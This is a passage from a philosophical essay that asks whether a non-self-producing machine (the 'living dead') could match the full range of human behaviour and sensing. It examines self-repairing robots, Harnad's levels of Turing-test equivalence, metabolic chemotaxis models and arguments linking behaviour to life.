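A second experiment came closer to self-repair. When its battery runs low, each link pulls in its magnets and lets go, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death. A tetrahedron attached itself to a spare link, dropped its "dead" walking stick, and toppled twice to get into position. It then picked up the spare and walked on with it.

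In every physical experiment, a human operator controlled the robots' links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed sequence. Folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron was especially hard. The team adjusted the track over 37 attempts while the operator learned to steer, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each in which the links moved at random. The flat shape formed in 44.3 per cent of them, and the tetrahedron never formed. They argue that longer simulations would eventually produce a tetrahedron because the physical robot formed one, and so the links could "grow" even if they acted randomly. The physical robot shows that a tetrahedron is possible, but it needed a trained operator to form one, and this doesn't show how long random movement would take.

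Even with a good automatic controller, these robots would not be autopoietic. They do not make their components, since people built the links from off-the-shelf parts and the robots only rearranged them. They do not make a boundary either, because the links form an open framework that encloses nothing. The robots are material and come apart when the power runs out, but this only superficially resembles a cell's dependence on its chemistry. The links detach because engineers programmed them to, since their permanent magnets would otherwise hold them together without power, and each link remains intact after detaching.

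In the announcement from Columbia Engineering, where he did the research, Wyder compares the robots to living things that absorb and integrate resources. The comparison fits the inputs and outputs, but an organism chemically breaks down food and builds its own molecules from it, whereas a Truss Link remains the same object after a robot absorbs it.

### Schwitzgebel's self-repairing robot

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that autopoiesis, or self-production, might require much less than a cell's chemistry. His *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* responds to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI could be conscious partly because AI systems do not produce themselves. Schwitzgebel sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis, but he argues that standard engineering could make an AI system autopoietic anyway.

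His imaginary robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault, for example in its left leg, it orders a new part, scans it on delivery, and installs it only if it is compatible. It can also replace a processor, because it has three and can run on two while it waits for the new one. A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings, and the robot checks the shell for cracks and replaces damaged sections.

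This robot does better than the Truss Links in two ways. It maintains an enclosing boundary, and it would fall apart without continual activity, although its modules would stay intact and someone could reassemble them. It falls short on production, because a factory makes the shell and everything inside it.

Schwitzgebel replies that humans also depend on deliveries from outside, such as vitamins and amino acids that our bodies cannot make. But our bodies join amino acids into proteins, and many vitamins help with the reactions that make other components, whereas the robot's replacement legs arrive ready-made. Under the 1974 key, a system can include parts it did not make only if they are permanent and help to make other parts. A replaceable leg used only for walking meets neither condition.

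Schwitzgebel's second reply is better. Suppose the leg arrives in three pieces and the robot joins them. The key explicitly allows a system to produce its parts by joining material from outside, and in the 1974 model a link is just two substrate particles combined. The robot has produced a component if its components are legs, but if they are the pieces, it has only arranged them. The key does not settle which description is correct. To pass it under the first description, the robot would still have to assemble all its replaceable parts, including its shell, and any part it did not assemble would have to be permanent and help to make the rest. That is much more than Schwitzgebel describes, but the key does not rule it out for a machine.

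Schwitzgebel also suggests that a desktop computer may already be minimally autopoietic, because it draws power to sustain an intricate electrical configuration, corrects errors and repels viruses. Here he has moved from self-production to self-maintenance, and Bich and Arnellos insist on the difference in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*. They argue against reading autopoiesis through the work of W. Ross Ashby, a cyberneticist who studied how systems keep themselves stable, and hold that autopoiesis necessarily involves both self-production and intrinsic instability. The computer stays stable but does not make its own parts, and its hardware is not intrinsically unstable, since it remains intact when switched off.

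A defender of the robot could instead draw its boundary more widely, since the robot, its suppliers and their factories might together form a network that produces all its own parts. Some enactivists argue that living things are autopoietic systems that extend beyond the organism's body. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, reply that this mistakes what autopoietic theory means by a living being, and they propose a more embodied definition. Even if the wider network were autopoietic, the robot would only be one of its parts, just as a ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, is only part of a cell. Varela, Maturana and Uribe give the ribosome as an example of something that is not itself autopoietic.

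### Which version the dilemma needs

The living dead could therefore differ in how much they do to keep themselves going. By assumption, every machine in the table has our full range of behavioural and sensing capacities, and all are material things without living cells.

| Machine | Makes its components? | Makes its boundary? | Depends on continual activity to stay in one piece? | Lacks autopoiesis? |
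|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wears out without maintaining itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recharges and avoids damage, but cannot repair itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replaces worn parts with ready-made ones | No | No, though it may maintain one | Possibly | Yes, unless self-maintenance is enough |
| Assembles all its replaceable parts from delivered pieces | Depends on what counts as a component | Depends on what counts as a component | Possibly | Disputed |
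| Makes all its parts from raw materials, including the tools that make them | Yes | Yes | Yes, by stipulation | No, unless autopoiesis requires chemistry |

The machine in the last row is artificial, but it is alive on the original definition and so is not one of the living dead. Biologists are also trying to build cells out of chemicals. Stano and Damiano (2023), in *Synthetic cell research*, explain that an autopoietic synthetic cell would need processes that depend on one another in a closed network, which raises both conceptual and practical difficulties. Such a cell could not serve as an example of the living dead in the dilemma, because the living dead must lack autopoiesis and a man-made system can have it.

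The argument needs only one possible system that has our capacities but lacks autopoiesis, so Degenaar and O'Regan can choose the clearest case, the machine in the first row, which is essentially the one they describe. Fell, Russell and Stewart say in *Seized by Agreement, Swamped by Understanding* that biology cannot draw a thoroughly clear line between living and non-living except in some very obvious cases. A machine that makes none of its parts and merely wears out is about as obvious as a case can be. It also lacks adaptive autonomy, so the argument still works against enactivists who require that instead of autopoiesis, whereas Schwitzgebel's robot might at least be a candidate for adaptive autonomy.

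The first machine does nothing to look after itself, so it may lack some of our capacities if the full range includes feeding, tending injuries and staying in working order for decades. The argument would then have to use a machine that recharges itself and replaces its own parts. Such a machine still lacks autopoiesis under the 1974 key and Varela's chemical definition, because it replaces its parts without producing them.

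The definition also affects what an autopoietic enactivist must prove to deny that the living dead are possible. On a strict definition, the enactivist must show that no machine in the first four rows could do everything we do. If self-maintenance is enough for autopoiesis, the enactivist only has to rule out the machines in the first two rows, and it is more plausible that a machine unable to repair itself would fall short of our abilities. But the enactivist must then accept that a robot with a supply of spare parts meets the self-production requirement, and so can no longer use that requirement to deny that the robot is conscious.

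## What "the full range" of behaviour and sensing covers

Degenaar and O'Regan give the living dead all our behavioural and sensing capacities, but never list those capacities. People eat, heal, grow, age and die, and they feel hunger, pain and fatigue. The battery-powered machine recharges instead of eating, does not heal, and eventually breaks down. Anyone who watched it long enough would notice these differences, so whether it has the full range depends on which of them count.

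### If metabolism counts

If the full range, B, includes everything a human body does, then it includes growth and healing, in which the body makes new cells from food. That is most of what autopoiesis, A, amounts to, so anything with B would have A more or less by definition. The living dead would then be impossible because of how B was defined, and we would have learned nothing about what machines can do.

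Eating does not require autopoiesis, because a machine can burn food for power without making any of its own parts. Growth and healing do require it, but only if the system has to make the new material itself.

An autopoietic enactivist gains very little by escaping the dilemma in this way. The battery-powered machine no longer counts as having B, but one can still ask whether a machine could have all our capacities except growth and healing, and whether it would be conscious. The enactivist has to answer these questions as before. Denying that behavioural zombies are possible also becomes a much weaker claim, because it now concerns only living things.

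Anyone who excludes growth and healing from the full range must explain why speaking and pointing belong in it. Excluding them just to keep the thought experiment possible would be no better than choosing a definition that rules it out.

### The capacities that Degenaar and O'Regan select

Degenaar and O'Regan's main text suggests that only sensing capacities and the behaviour that expresses them matter, so pointing at a red cup counts and digesting lunch does not. They compare this with intelligence. Acting intelligently and lifting heavy weights are both bodily capacities, but nobody thinks strength is part of intelligence.

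Degenaar and O'Regan also appeal to the way people learn the concept of conscious perception, which does not seem to involve any knowledge of metabolism. Netland questions this argument by comparing perception to Venus. People learn to pick out Venus by its place and brightness in the night sky without learning its mass or orbit, and perhaps perceptual behaviour is also only the visible sign of something else. He ends up accepting that perception is different, since a "real" perception hidden behind the behaviour would no longer be recognisable as perception. But he thinks Degenaar and O'Regan describe the behaviour too thinly, because we also see other people respond to things that matter to them, as when a footballer treats a rolling ball as a chance to score.

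Hunger, thirst and pain are the hardest cases for the selection. Degenaar and O'Regan exclude hunger and pain from perceptual consciousness, yet they mention thirst when they discuss the emotional side of perception. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water tends to pick it up and drink rather than inspect it neutrally. Netland also cites studies that link mood to how steep things look, and depression to the perception of contrast. A machine with no counterpart of thirst or mood would therefore notice different things from us and respond to them differently. A low battery would be a poor substitute for thirst, because it would attract the machine to sockets rather than water.

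So the range has to include some registering of the system's own condition, at least as far as this affects what the system notices and does. Netland objects that a tendency to comfort a sad friend does not explain what motivates the comforting. That is a fair objection to a theory of emotional experience, but B requires only the tendency. Whether the machine feels anything when it reaches for the glass is a question about consciousness, and building the answer into B would decide the dispute in advance.

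Human cases give the selection some support. A patient fed through a vein does not eat, and some people are born unable to feel pain, but they can all see. Degenaar and O'Regan add two imaginary cases: an organism that a drug stops from developing any new perceptual capacities, and the philosopher Donald Davidson's "swampman", a creature that comes into existence by accident and so never grew up. They find no good reason to deny experience in either case. But the patient, the drugged organism and the swampman all have a metabolism, so an autopoietic enactivist can agree that each of them sees and still insist that seeing requires self-production.

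### A person and her double

Suppose a woman called Ruth has a battery-powered double that looks and talks like her, and someone keeps it charged. The table compares them under three kinds of trouble, assuming nobody has built any special effects into the double.

| Trouble | After an hour | After a month | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food | Both may mention lunch | Ruth is very thin and weak, or dead; the double is unchanged | Ruth could not have survived; the double may have worn out, but not from hunger |
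| A cut | Both have pulled away and complained; only Ruth has bled | Ruth has healed; the double still has a slit in its casing | Ruth has a faint scar at most; the double still has the slit |
| An infection | Neither shows anything | Ruth has probably had a fever and recovered; the double has not been ill | Ruth may still be immune; the double never needed to be |

Apart from the blood, the double matches Ruth well over an hour but poorly over a month. Even without these problems, the two would differ after twenty years, because Ruth would have eaten about 22,000 meals, at three a day, and would look twenty years older.

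An engineer could make the double respond outwardly much as Ruth does by giving it a reservoir of red liquid under its skin, a heater to imitate fever, and padding that slowly deflates when it misses meals. But it would not undergo the same processes. Ruth gets thinner because her body breaks down its own fat and muscle for energy, while the double gets thinner because a program has counted the missed meals and opened a valve.

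In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1994) makes a similar point about a simulated forest fire. Even if a computer gave people the sight, heat, sound and smell of a burning forest, there would be no fire to spread to real trees. Similarly, the double can cough and go to bed as if ill, but the person at the next desk will not catch anything from it.

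The same distinction is much harder to draw for pointing or speaking. If the double points to the red cup whenever someone asks, even after the cups change places, it can pick out the cup and doesn't merely appear to. A smooth patch of skin, by contrast, can look healed when nothing has healed. This difference is a better reason for the selection than the way children learn words, because it separates capacities that consist in performance from processes that a performance can only imitate. An autopoietic enactivist will say that conscious seeing is more like healing than like pointing, but that is a claim about consciousness, and both sides can still agree that the double can point.

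It also matters who does the repairs. If technicians replace the double's skin overnight, it looks healed in the morning but cannot heal. If it patches itself from a store of ready-made skin, it can repair itself, and a large enough store might last twenty years. So matching a human outwardly for a whole lifetime does not by itself imply autopoiesis.

### Harnad's levels of equivalence

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to replace the question whether machines can think with a test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges versions of this test by how much of a human being the machine must match:

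- At t1, where the "t" stands for "toy", it matches only a fragment of what people can do, such as playing chess.
- At T2 it matches everything that a pen pal can do with words.
- At T3 it is a robot that also matches what people can do with objects, events and other people in the world.
- At T4 it also matches our internal workings, so closely that surgeons could swap parts between it and a person, although its parts are synthetic.
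- At T5 it consists of the same biological molecules as we do and is physically indistinguishable from us.

The living dead belong at T3 in Harnad's hierarchy, above a guided missile, which is at t1. T2 is too low because B includes sensing. Harnad points out that someone could enclose a blue object with a letter and ask the pen pal about it, and a computer without sense organs would be unable to answer. T4 is too high because if the machine's cells could replace ours at any scale, they would have to renew themselves as ours do, and the machine would be autopoietic on any definition that does not mention particular materials.

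Harnad admits that the upper limit of T3 is blurred. He says a robot must match our facial expressions, and arguably also our blushing, heart rate and pupil dilation. The same reasoning could extend to bleeding when cut and having flesh inside, but he allows a T3 robot to differ from us in these ways. He gives no principle for drawing the line there.

Harnad's own thought experiment shows the difficulty. You learn that nine close friends you have known for forty years are all man-made. Three reach only T3, three reach T4 and three reach T5. All nine cry when you hurt them, but the T3 friends do not bleed, and the T4 friends bleed the wrong kind of blood. Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expects the answer "none". That answer is plausible, but forty years of friendship include kitchen accidents and bouts of flu, and you would surely have noticed a friend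 who never bled. Either T3 includes a convincing imitation of bleeding, or you would have discovered what the T3 friends were, though the moral answer does not seem to depend on which is true.

In the 1994 paper Harnad asks whether T3 should also include feeding oneself, surviving and reproducing. Natural selection would certainly select against a failure in any of them. He worries that these abilities might require the same molecules as the rest of life on Earth, in which case only a T4 machine would pass, but he bets that they do not. He also thinks that if a synthetic species could eat, survive and reproduce among natural ones, nobody would have grounds to deny that it was alive.

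Even such a species might lack autopoiesis. Each individual could build its young from raw materials and burn food for power, yet never renew any part of itself. It would be alive by Harnad's standard and still satisfy the definition of the living dead. So adding reproduction to the range, unlike adding growth and healing, does not make the living dead impossible by definition.

### What a person did and what a person would do

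A robot that replayed a recording of Ruth's movements might match her perfectly for an hour if nothing unexpected happened. But it would not have her capacities, because a capacity depends on what a system would do in situations that may never arise. In Degenaar and O'Regan's example, being able to cycle includes being able to keep one's balance despite wind and bumps, avoid obstacles and take a curve.

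People do not all respond alike, so a machine matches what they actually do if, in every situation that has come up, it has done something a person might do. It matches what they would do if the same holds for every situation that could come up. The recording may meet the first standard, but it fails the second because it would not respond as a person might if someone interrupted it.

B requires the second standard. Harnad likewise insists that to pass his tests a machine must have the capacity to go on for a lifetime, and that fooling judges in one session, or even seventy, is not enough. A capacity also need not show itself in any particular act. Degenaar and O'Regan note that being able to see that a line is straight does not incline people to run their eyes along it. An hour of observation can therefore give evidence of B but cannot establish it. Even a match in every possible situation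 would not settle how the machine produces its responses. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, imagined a machine that converses by looking up every response in a table.

By this standard, comparing Ruth with the double for only an hour does not remove healing from the range. Even during that hour, Ruth has the capacity to heal within a month if someone cut her, and the double lacks it. To leave healing out, one must limit which responses count, not just how long the observer watches.

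The range could include every situation, but only what happens within a day of it. The double would then have to flinch at a cut, look for food after missing a meal and tire towards evening, but it would not have to heal, waste away or grow old. This may be enough for perception, since a person who will die tonight can see as well this morning as someone with forty years to live. But a day is too short to learn a language or get to know a friend, and these are much closer to perceiving than healing is. The range can still include these slower skills, because their definitions don't require a system to make its own parts.

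B would then cover what people can do and sense, quickly or slowly. It would include how hunger, pain and fatigue change what they notice and do, but not the bodily processes behind those changes. The original machine qualifies only if its designers gave it something that works like hunger, pain and fatigue, as its emotional behaviour suggests they did. An autopoietic enactivist who denies that the living dead are possible must then name something within this range that a machine could not do without producing its own parts, and explain why.

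## Arguments that only a living system could do all that we do

An autopoietic enactivist who denies that the living dead are possible has to treat self-production as an enabling condition of our full range of capacities. On this view, no machine could talk, cook and make friends as people do unless it also made its own parts.

Arguments that only a living system could do all that we do start from differences between organisms and machines. But a difference in how something works need not limit what it can do. Leaves and solar panels both capture sunlight, though by quite different processes. Each argument must therefore also show that nothing other than an organism could do the same things.

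### Ready-made bodies

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describe a bacterium's self-production and its interactions with its surroundings as two aspects of the same organisation, because the bacterium senses and moves by the same kinds of chemical change that it uses to process energy internally. A robot's designer, by contrast, starts with finished motors, sensors and processors and connects them.

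Ready-made parts could limit what the robot can do. Living tissue changes with use without anyone having planned it. Muscle thickens with exercise, and skin hardens where a shoe rubs it. A ready-made part responds only in the ways its manufacturer built in, so the more unforeseen situations the robot meets, the more often its parts will fail to adjust.

The best reply comes from Moreno and Etxeberria's own account of larger animals. As some organisms that depended on movement grew bigger, they developed a specialised system for sensing and moving. Metabolism still builds and maintains this system, but its moment-to-moment activity is decoupled from metabolism. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003), a draft by Barandiaran, makes such decoupling part of the definition of adaptive behaviour. Humans are among these larger animals. If metabolism contributes to our movements mainly by building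 and maintaining the system that controls them, a factory could build a controller for a machine and technicians could maintain it.

Hunger and fatigue still affect what people do, so the decoupling is not complete. Even so, the argument shows only that organisms acquire their agency differently from robots. Moreno and Etxeberria themselves ask whether agency could be based on other organising principles. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno also distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest agent that could exist. Facts about bacteria are much better evidence about the first than about the second.

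### Robots with nothing at stake

A robot's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes its movements, whereas a program without a body has no such loop. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, think an agent needs this loop but also needs adaptivity and "constitutive autonomy", which is roughly the same as organisational autonomy. Without these, they argue, things matter only from the designer's point of view.

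That is mostly an argument about meaning, which a robot might lack even if it behaved exactly as we do. Froese and Ziemke accept that the limitation might not matter to engineers. But they also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had observed about a decade earlier that living things behaved more robustly and flexibly than any artificial system so far, and that robots had not matched even insects. Brooks wondered whether everyone had missed some general truth about living systems.

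Adaptivity is a plausible candidate for that truth. It gives an organism a signal that something is going wrong, whatever the cause. A robot without such a signal depends on its designers to anticipate each kind of failure.

Engineers can, however, supply a signal like this without self-production. A robot can monitor its battery charge, motor temperature and joint strain, and change its behaviour when any of them approaches a dangerous level. *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) discusses a proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio to build robots from soft, easily damaged materials, so that they have to keep their bodies within a narrow range of safe states. Such a robot would have a good deal at stake, but it would not make its own parts.

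Brooks's observation is also weak evidence for a permanent limit. The robots of the 1990s lacked autonomy, but they also had slow processors and poor sensors, and any of these could explain why they did worse than insects.

### A simulated cell that steers by its metabolism

A computer model gives a much more precise account of what metabolism can do for behaviour. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria whose metabolism directly controls their movement. The bacteria move towards or away from chemicals (chemotaxis) by alternating between "running" in a straight line and "tumbling" into a random new direction.

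Each simulated bacterium has a metabolism that boils down to one reaction. Let M be a material resource, E a source of energy, C a catalyst and W waste. The reaction is then

M + E + C → 2C + W.

The catalyst helps make more of itself but also decays, so it disappears if M and E run out. The bacterium takes in both resources from its surroundings, at a rate that depends on how much is there.

Only one further rule connects this chemistry to movement, which is that the bacterium's chance of tumbling at each time step is proportional to its concentration of C. If the chance is one in a hundred, it runs for about a hundred steps before turning, and if it is one in two, for about one. A well-fed bacterium therefore turns so often that it stays roughly in place, while a hungry one wanders off. The bacterium has no sensors for food and does not compare places.

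Egbert and colleagues spaced 100 of these bacteria evenly in a square 200 units across and updated their chemistry and position step by step. They varied the surroundings in six experiments. The last column of the table lists what a controller without a metabolism would need to produce the same movements.

| Surroundings | What the bacteria did | What a non-metabolic controller would need |
|---|---|---|
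| One area rich in both resources | Gathered there | Sensors for the resources |
| The same area, plus a second pair of resources everywhere, at half the first pair's peak concentration | Mostly stayed where they were | Sensors for both pairs, and a rule to stop when either is sufficient |
| Two rich areas, one for each pair; halfway through, a chemical that blocks the use of one pair | Gathered in both areas, then left the one whose food they could no longer use | A sensor for the blocking chemical |
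| Food everywhere; halfway through, a toxin concentrated in one place | Moved away from the toxin | A sensor for the toxin |
| Food on the right that is usable only with a chemical found in a strip on the left | Gathered on the right only if they had already visited the strip | A memory of the visit |
| Two resources that increase in perpendicular directions, plus a patch of toxin | Gathered where the combined effect let their metabolism keep going | A rule that weighs all three chemicals |

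The simulated bacteria do all this with one reaction and one rule. They respond to how their surroundings affect their metabolism, so they do not need a separate mechanism for each chemical. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are toxic separately but nourishing together. A bacterium that steers by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either compound alone, even if none of its ancestors had encountered them. A bacterium that relied on sensors for particular chemicals would first have to evolve the machinery to do this.

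Egbert and colleagues did not test a rival controller in these six environments, but real bacteria provide an example of one. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores some that it metabolises extensively. Its sensors respond to the chemicals themselves, regardless of how those chemicals affect its metabolism. Later work found that metabolism also influences movement in several species, including *E. coli*, and is the dominant influence in *Azospirillum brasilense*. Bacteria have therefore evolved both kinds of control and can find food with either.

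Self-production is not essential to the model's behaviour either. Egbert and colleagues say that C does not strictly need to make more C. A simpler reaction that turned resources into a product that affected tumbling would have produced much of the same behaviour. An engineer could put such a reaction in a factory-made capsule, let in the surrounding water, and connect the capsule to a robot's motor. If the capsule contained the enzymes of a real metabolism, the robot would even avoid unfamiliar poisons that interfered with those enzymes.

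A later model did compare the two kinds of control directly. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gave a simulated bacterium two ways to die. Its metabolism could run down from lack of food, or it could grow so much that the cell burst. He then tested four controllers, each with parameters chosen to keep the bacterium alive in as many conditions as possible:

- The first responded only to the concentration of food.
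- The second responded only to the concentration of metabolic products.
- The third responded only to whether those products were increasing or decreasing.
- The fourth switched between the first and the third.

The first three controllers all let the bacterium die in some conditions that it could have survived. For example, the first does nothing when food is at the target level, even if the bacterium is so depleted that it needs more than usual to recover, because the controller has no information about the bacterium's internal state. The fourth controller kept the bacterium alive in more conditions than any of the others.

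A system that has to protect something fragile does better if it can monitor its own condition as well as its surroundings. But a machine can monitor its condition with a gauge. Egbert's first controller fails because it ignores the metabolism, and the same controller in a robot would fail if it ignored the battery. Neither model contains a behaviour that only a self-producing system could achieve, although in the first, metabolism readily provides responses that an engineer would have to add one at a time.

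### Keeping a brain alive in a vat

Another way to test how much behaviour depends on a living body is to imagine taking away a person's body. In a familiar thought experiment, surgeons keep a brain alive in a vat while a supercomputer sends its nerves the signals they would normally receive, and the brain's experiences continue as before. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) asked what the vat would have to do for this to work.

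First, the vat would have to feed the brain. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Each region's need for blood changes from moment to moment with its activity, so a steady supply of nutrients would not be enough. The vat would have to respond to these changes as they happened.

The support system would also have to respond to the brain. When the brain needs more glucose, it can trigger the release of hormones that raise blood glucose, and these hormones in turn affect the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson describe many loops of this kind and conclude that the brain and its support system would have to regulate each other. They add that most brain activity is spontaneous, and cite an estimate that the brain uses no more than 1 per cent of its energy to respond to demands from its surroundings.

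The supercomputer's task would be just as hard. It would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements that the brain was trying to make. It would also have to imitate muscles, whose responses don't depend on nerve signals alone. In the mollusc *Aplysia*, the response of the feeding muscles also depends on their recent history, so successful feeding depends on both the muscles and the nervous system. Cosmelli and Thompson find it hard to imagine that a computer could imitate all this by stimulating nerve endings, and they think the brain would need real sense organs and muscles.

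They conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body, and that brain and vat together would be an autonomous agent in the world. They call this a null hypothesis, a default assumption that evidence could overturn. Their subject is the biological basis of consciousness, but one can adapt the argument to behaviour. The adapted argument is that human behaviour needs a brain and a brain needs a living body, so human behaviour needs a living body.

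The first step of the adapted argument assumes what it has to prove, because the living dead do not have brains like ours. Much of what the vat does is keep neurons alive, for example by supplying glucose, which a machine with an electric controller does not need. The machine would need counterparts only for the processes that also shape behaviour, such as the effects of hormones on mood or the way muscles respond to their recent use. Because a body is difficult to imitate, there is good reason to give a machine a real one, as Degenaar and O'Regan did.

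Even a living brain might not need a body that produces itself. Cosmelli and Thompson allow an engineer to replace the brain's blood vessels with synthetic ones, provided these are as selective and responsive as the originals. They require the whole system to regulate the flow of matter and energy through it, but a pump can help regulate that flow without making other pumps. The neurons would still be living cells, so a person with these synthetic vessels would not be a clear case of the living dead. But the argument establishes a need for regulation, and Cosmelli and Thompson would need a further argument to establish a need for autopoiesis, or self-production.

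### Finding new uses for things

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that organisms, unlike algorithms, can discover new uses for objects in an open world. A screwdriver, for example, can open a tin of paint, wedge a window or hold up a tomato plant. Nobody could write a complete list of its uses, because new ones depend on whatever other objects and needs turn up.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) traces the difference to autopoiesis. An organism has to keep producing itself to go on existing, so it has a goal that nobody gave it. It pursues this goal in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and where much of the work is finding out what the problem is. An algorithm exists in a small world made up of its instructions, computing environment and data. People have defined everything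 in that world in advance, including the goal. According to Jaeger, the algorithm therefore cannot change how it frames a situation.

The argument is partly about what machines can do. Jaeger lists seven features of general intelligence and holds that only reasoning, problem solving and some forms of learning can be algorithmic. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. A machine that lacked these would soon behave differently from a person.

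But a system can find a new use for something without a list of all its uses. Suppose a robot sees that a screwdriver is thin and stiff, predicts that pushing it under the lid of a paint tin will lift the lid, and tries it. Its programmers need not have thought of paint tins. Jaeger could answer that they must still have provided the categories "thin" and "stiff", or the data from which the robot learned them, so the robot can only recombine what they gave it. But a robot that acts in the world also generates data its programmers never had, for example by seeing that the lid bends. People also depend on the senses and learning abilities they were born with, and they still find new uses for screwdrivers.

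Jaeger's own examples make the behavioural claim look doubtful. He writes that a purely formal system can have no double meanings, yet language models can explain puns. He would call this mimicry, and he accepts that algorithms may outperform people at specific tasks. But the living dead need only mimic us successfully, so if a machine can explain new puns as reliably as people can, it has the relevant capacity, whether or not it understands them.

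The argument also has a gap, because it covers only algorithms and not all non-living things. The living dead only have to lack autopoiesis; they don't have to be digital computers. Jaeger says that real artificial agency would take radically new materials and computer architectures, and predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. To rule out the living dead, he would have to show that only a self-producing system could escape the limits of algorithms.

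### Computability, size and energy

A function is computable if a finite step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input. Mathematicians have proved that some functions are not computable, so one could try to show that human behaviour involves one of them. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) want cognitive scientists to explore this possibility. But they point out that the existing proofs of non-computability in physics rely on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision. The proofs apply to mathematical models of physical systems, and nobody has shown that they apply to nature.

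One person's behaviour over a lifetime is unlikely to be uncomputable. People live for a limited time and can distinguish only so many stimuli at any moment, so the number of sequences of stimuli they could receive is enormous but finite. For each sequence, one could in principle write down something that a person might do next. The result is a finite table, and looking up entries in a finite table is computable, so some algorithm matches everything a person would do.

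Nobody could build the table, because even if a person received only one of two possible stimuli each second for 80 years, the number of possible complete sequences would have about 760 million digits. We can therefore infer very little about what is physically possible from what is computable. An argument against the living dead would have to show that every non-living mechanism with our capacities would be too big or too slow, or would need too much energy.

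Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss the Watt governor, a simple mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. An algorithm can describe its behaviour, but a governor that actually ran the algorithm would perform much worse. Physical processes can thus outperform step-by-step calculation. They can do so without life, since the governor is made of metal and does not produce itself, so a designer of the living dead is free to use them.

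In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) base the argument on energy use. In an ordinary computer, moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly a hundred times as much power as the arithmetic. Brains avoid this because they store and process information in the same place. Ororbia and Friston therefore recommend "mortal" computation, in which a program is inseparable from its hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. They suggest that machines may need it to match the full variety of human behaviour, and link intelligent behaviour to the struggle to keep existing.

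The energy saving does not depend on that struggle. Ororbia and Friston give the example of a chip that processes information within its memory, and a factory would make it like any other chip. They also appeal to Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at *k* × *T* × ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. But this minimum is the same for a cell and a chip at the same temperature. The argument gives engineers a good reason to imitate brains in one respect, but it does not show that the imitation must be alive.

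Some current arguments from metabolism allow that machines could behave as we do. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism and that computation alone cannot produce it. They agree with the philosopher John Searle that a robot's behaviour could look "indistinguishable from genuine agency" without there being anything it is like to be the robot. They therefore accept that behavioural zombies are possible and do not have to show that behaviour requires life.

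### Replacing what metabolism contributes

In each reply so far, the critic proposes something other than metabolism that could make the same contribution to behaviour. This is a functionalist reply. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what causes them and what they cause, not on what they are made of. Harrison and colleagues quote an extreme version from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". But the reply depends only on a claim about behaviour, so someone who rejects functionalism about consciousness can also use it.

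To make it precise, let *m* be the state of a person's metabolism and *s* the current stimulus. Together they determine what the person does, *g*(*m*, *s*), and the next metabolic state, *h*(*m*, *s*). For simplicity this leaves out the rest of the person's state, as well as chance. A machine can match the person if there is a translation *T* from metabolic states to states of the machine such that

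- the machine in state *T*(*m*) does what the person in state *m* would do, for every stimulus; and
- it then moves to state *T*(*h*(*m*, *s*)), which corresponds to the person's next state.

Suppose Ruth's blood sugar falls during a long meeting, and she becomes irritable and starts to think about lunch. Her double could have a stored number that falls with time and effort and makes it irritable in the same way. The number has to change when Ruth's blood sugar changes and have the same effects, but the two conditions don't require the double to produce its own parts.

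Metabolism also builds and repairs the body, which the translation may seem to leave out. A machine can get its parts from a factory, but an autopoietic enactivist can object that building and controlling are not so separate in the brain. When a person learns, cells make new proteins and change the connections between neurons, so metabolism rebuilds the controller while it is in use. This is true, so the machine's controller must be able to change just as much. But it can do so by altering stored values or the settings of existing components, because the new connections matter for behaviour only in how they change what the person does later.

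Cosmelli and Thompson's account of the brain suggests a stronger objection. They argue that brain and body are so closely coupled that one cannot separate any variable's contribution from the state of the whole system. If so, an engineer could not replace metabolism one function at a time, but could still replace all the coupled variables together. Egbert's simulated bacteria are a very small example, since a computer with no metabolism calculated how their chemicals affected one another and how they moved.

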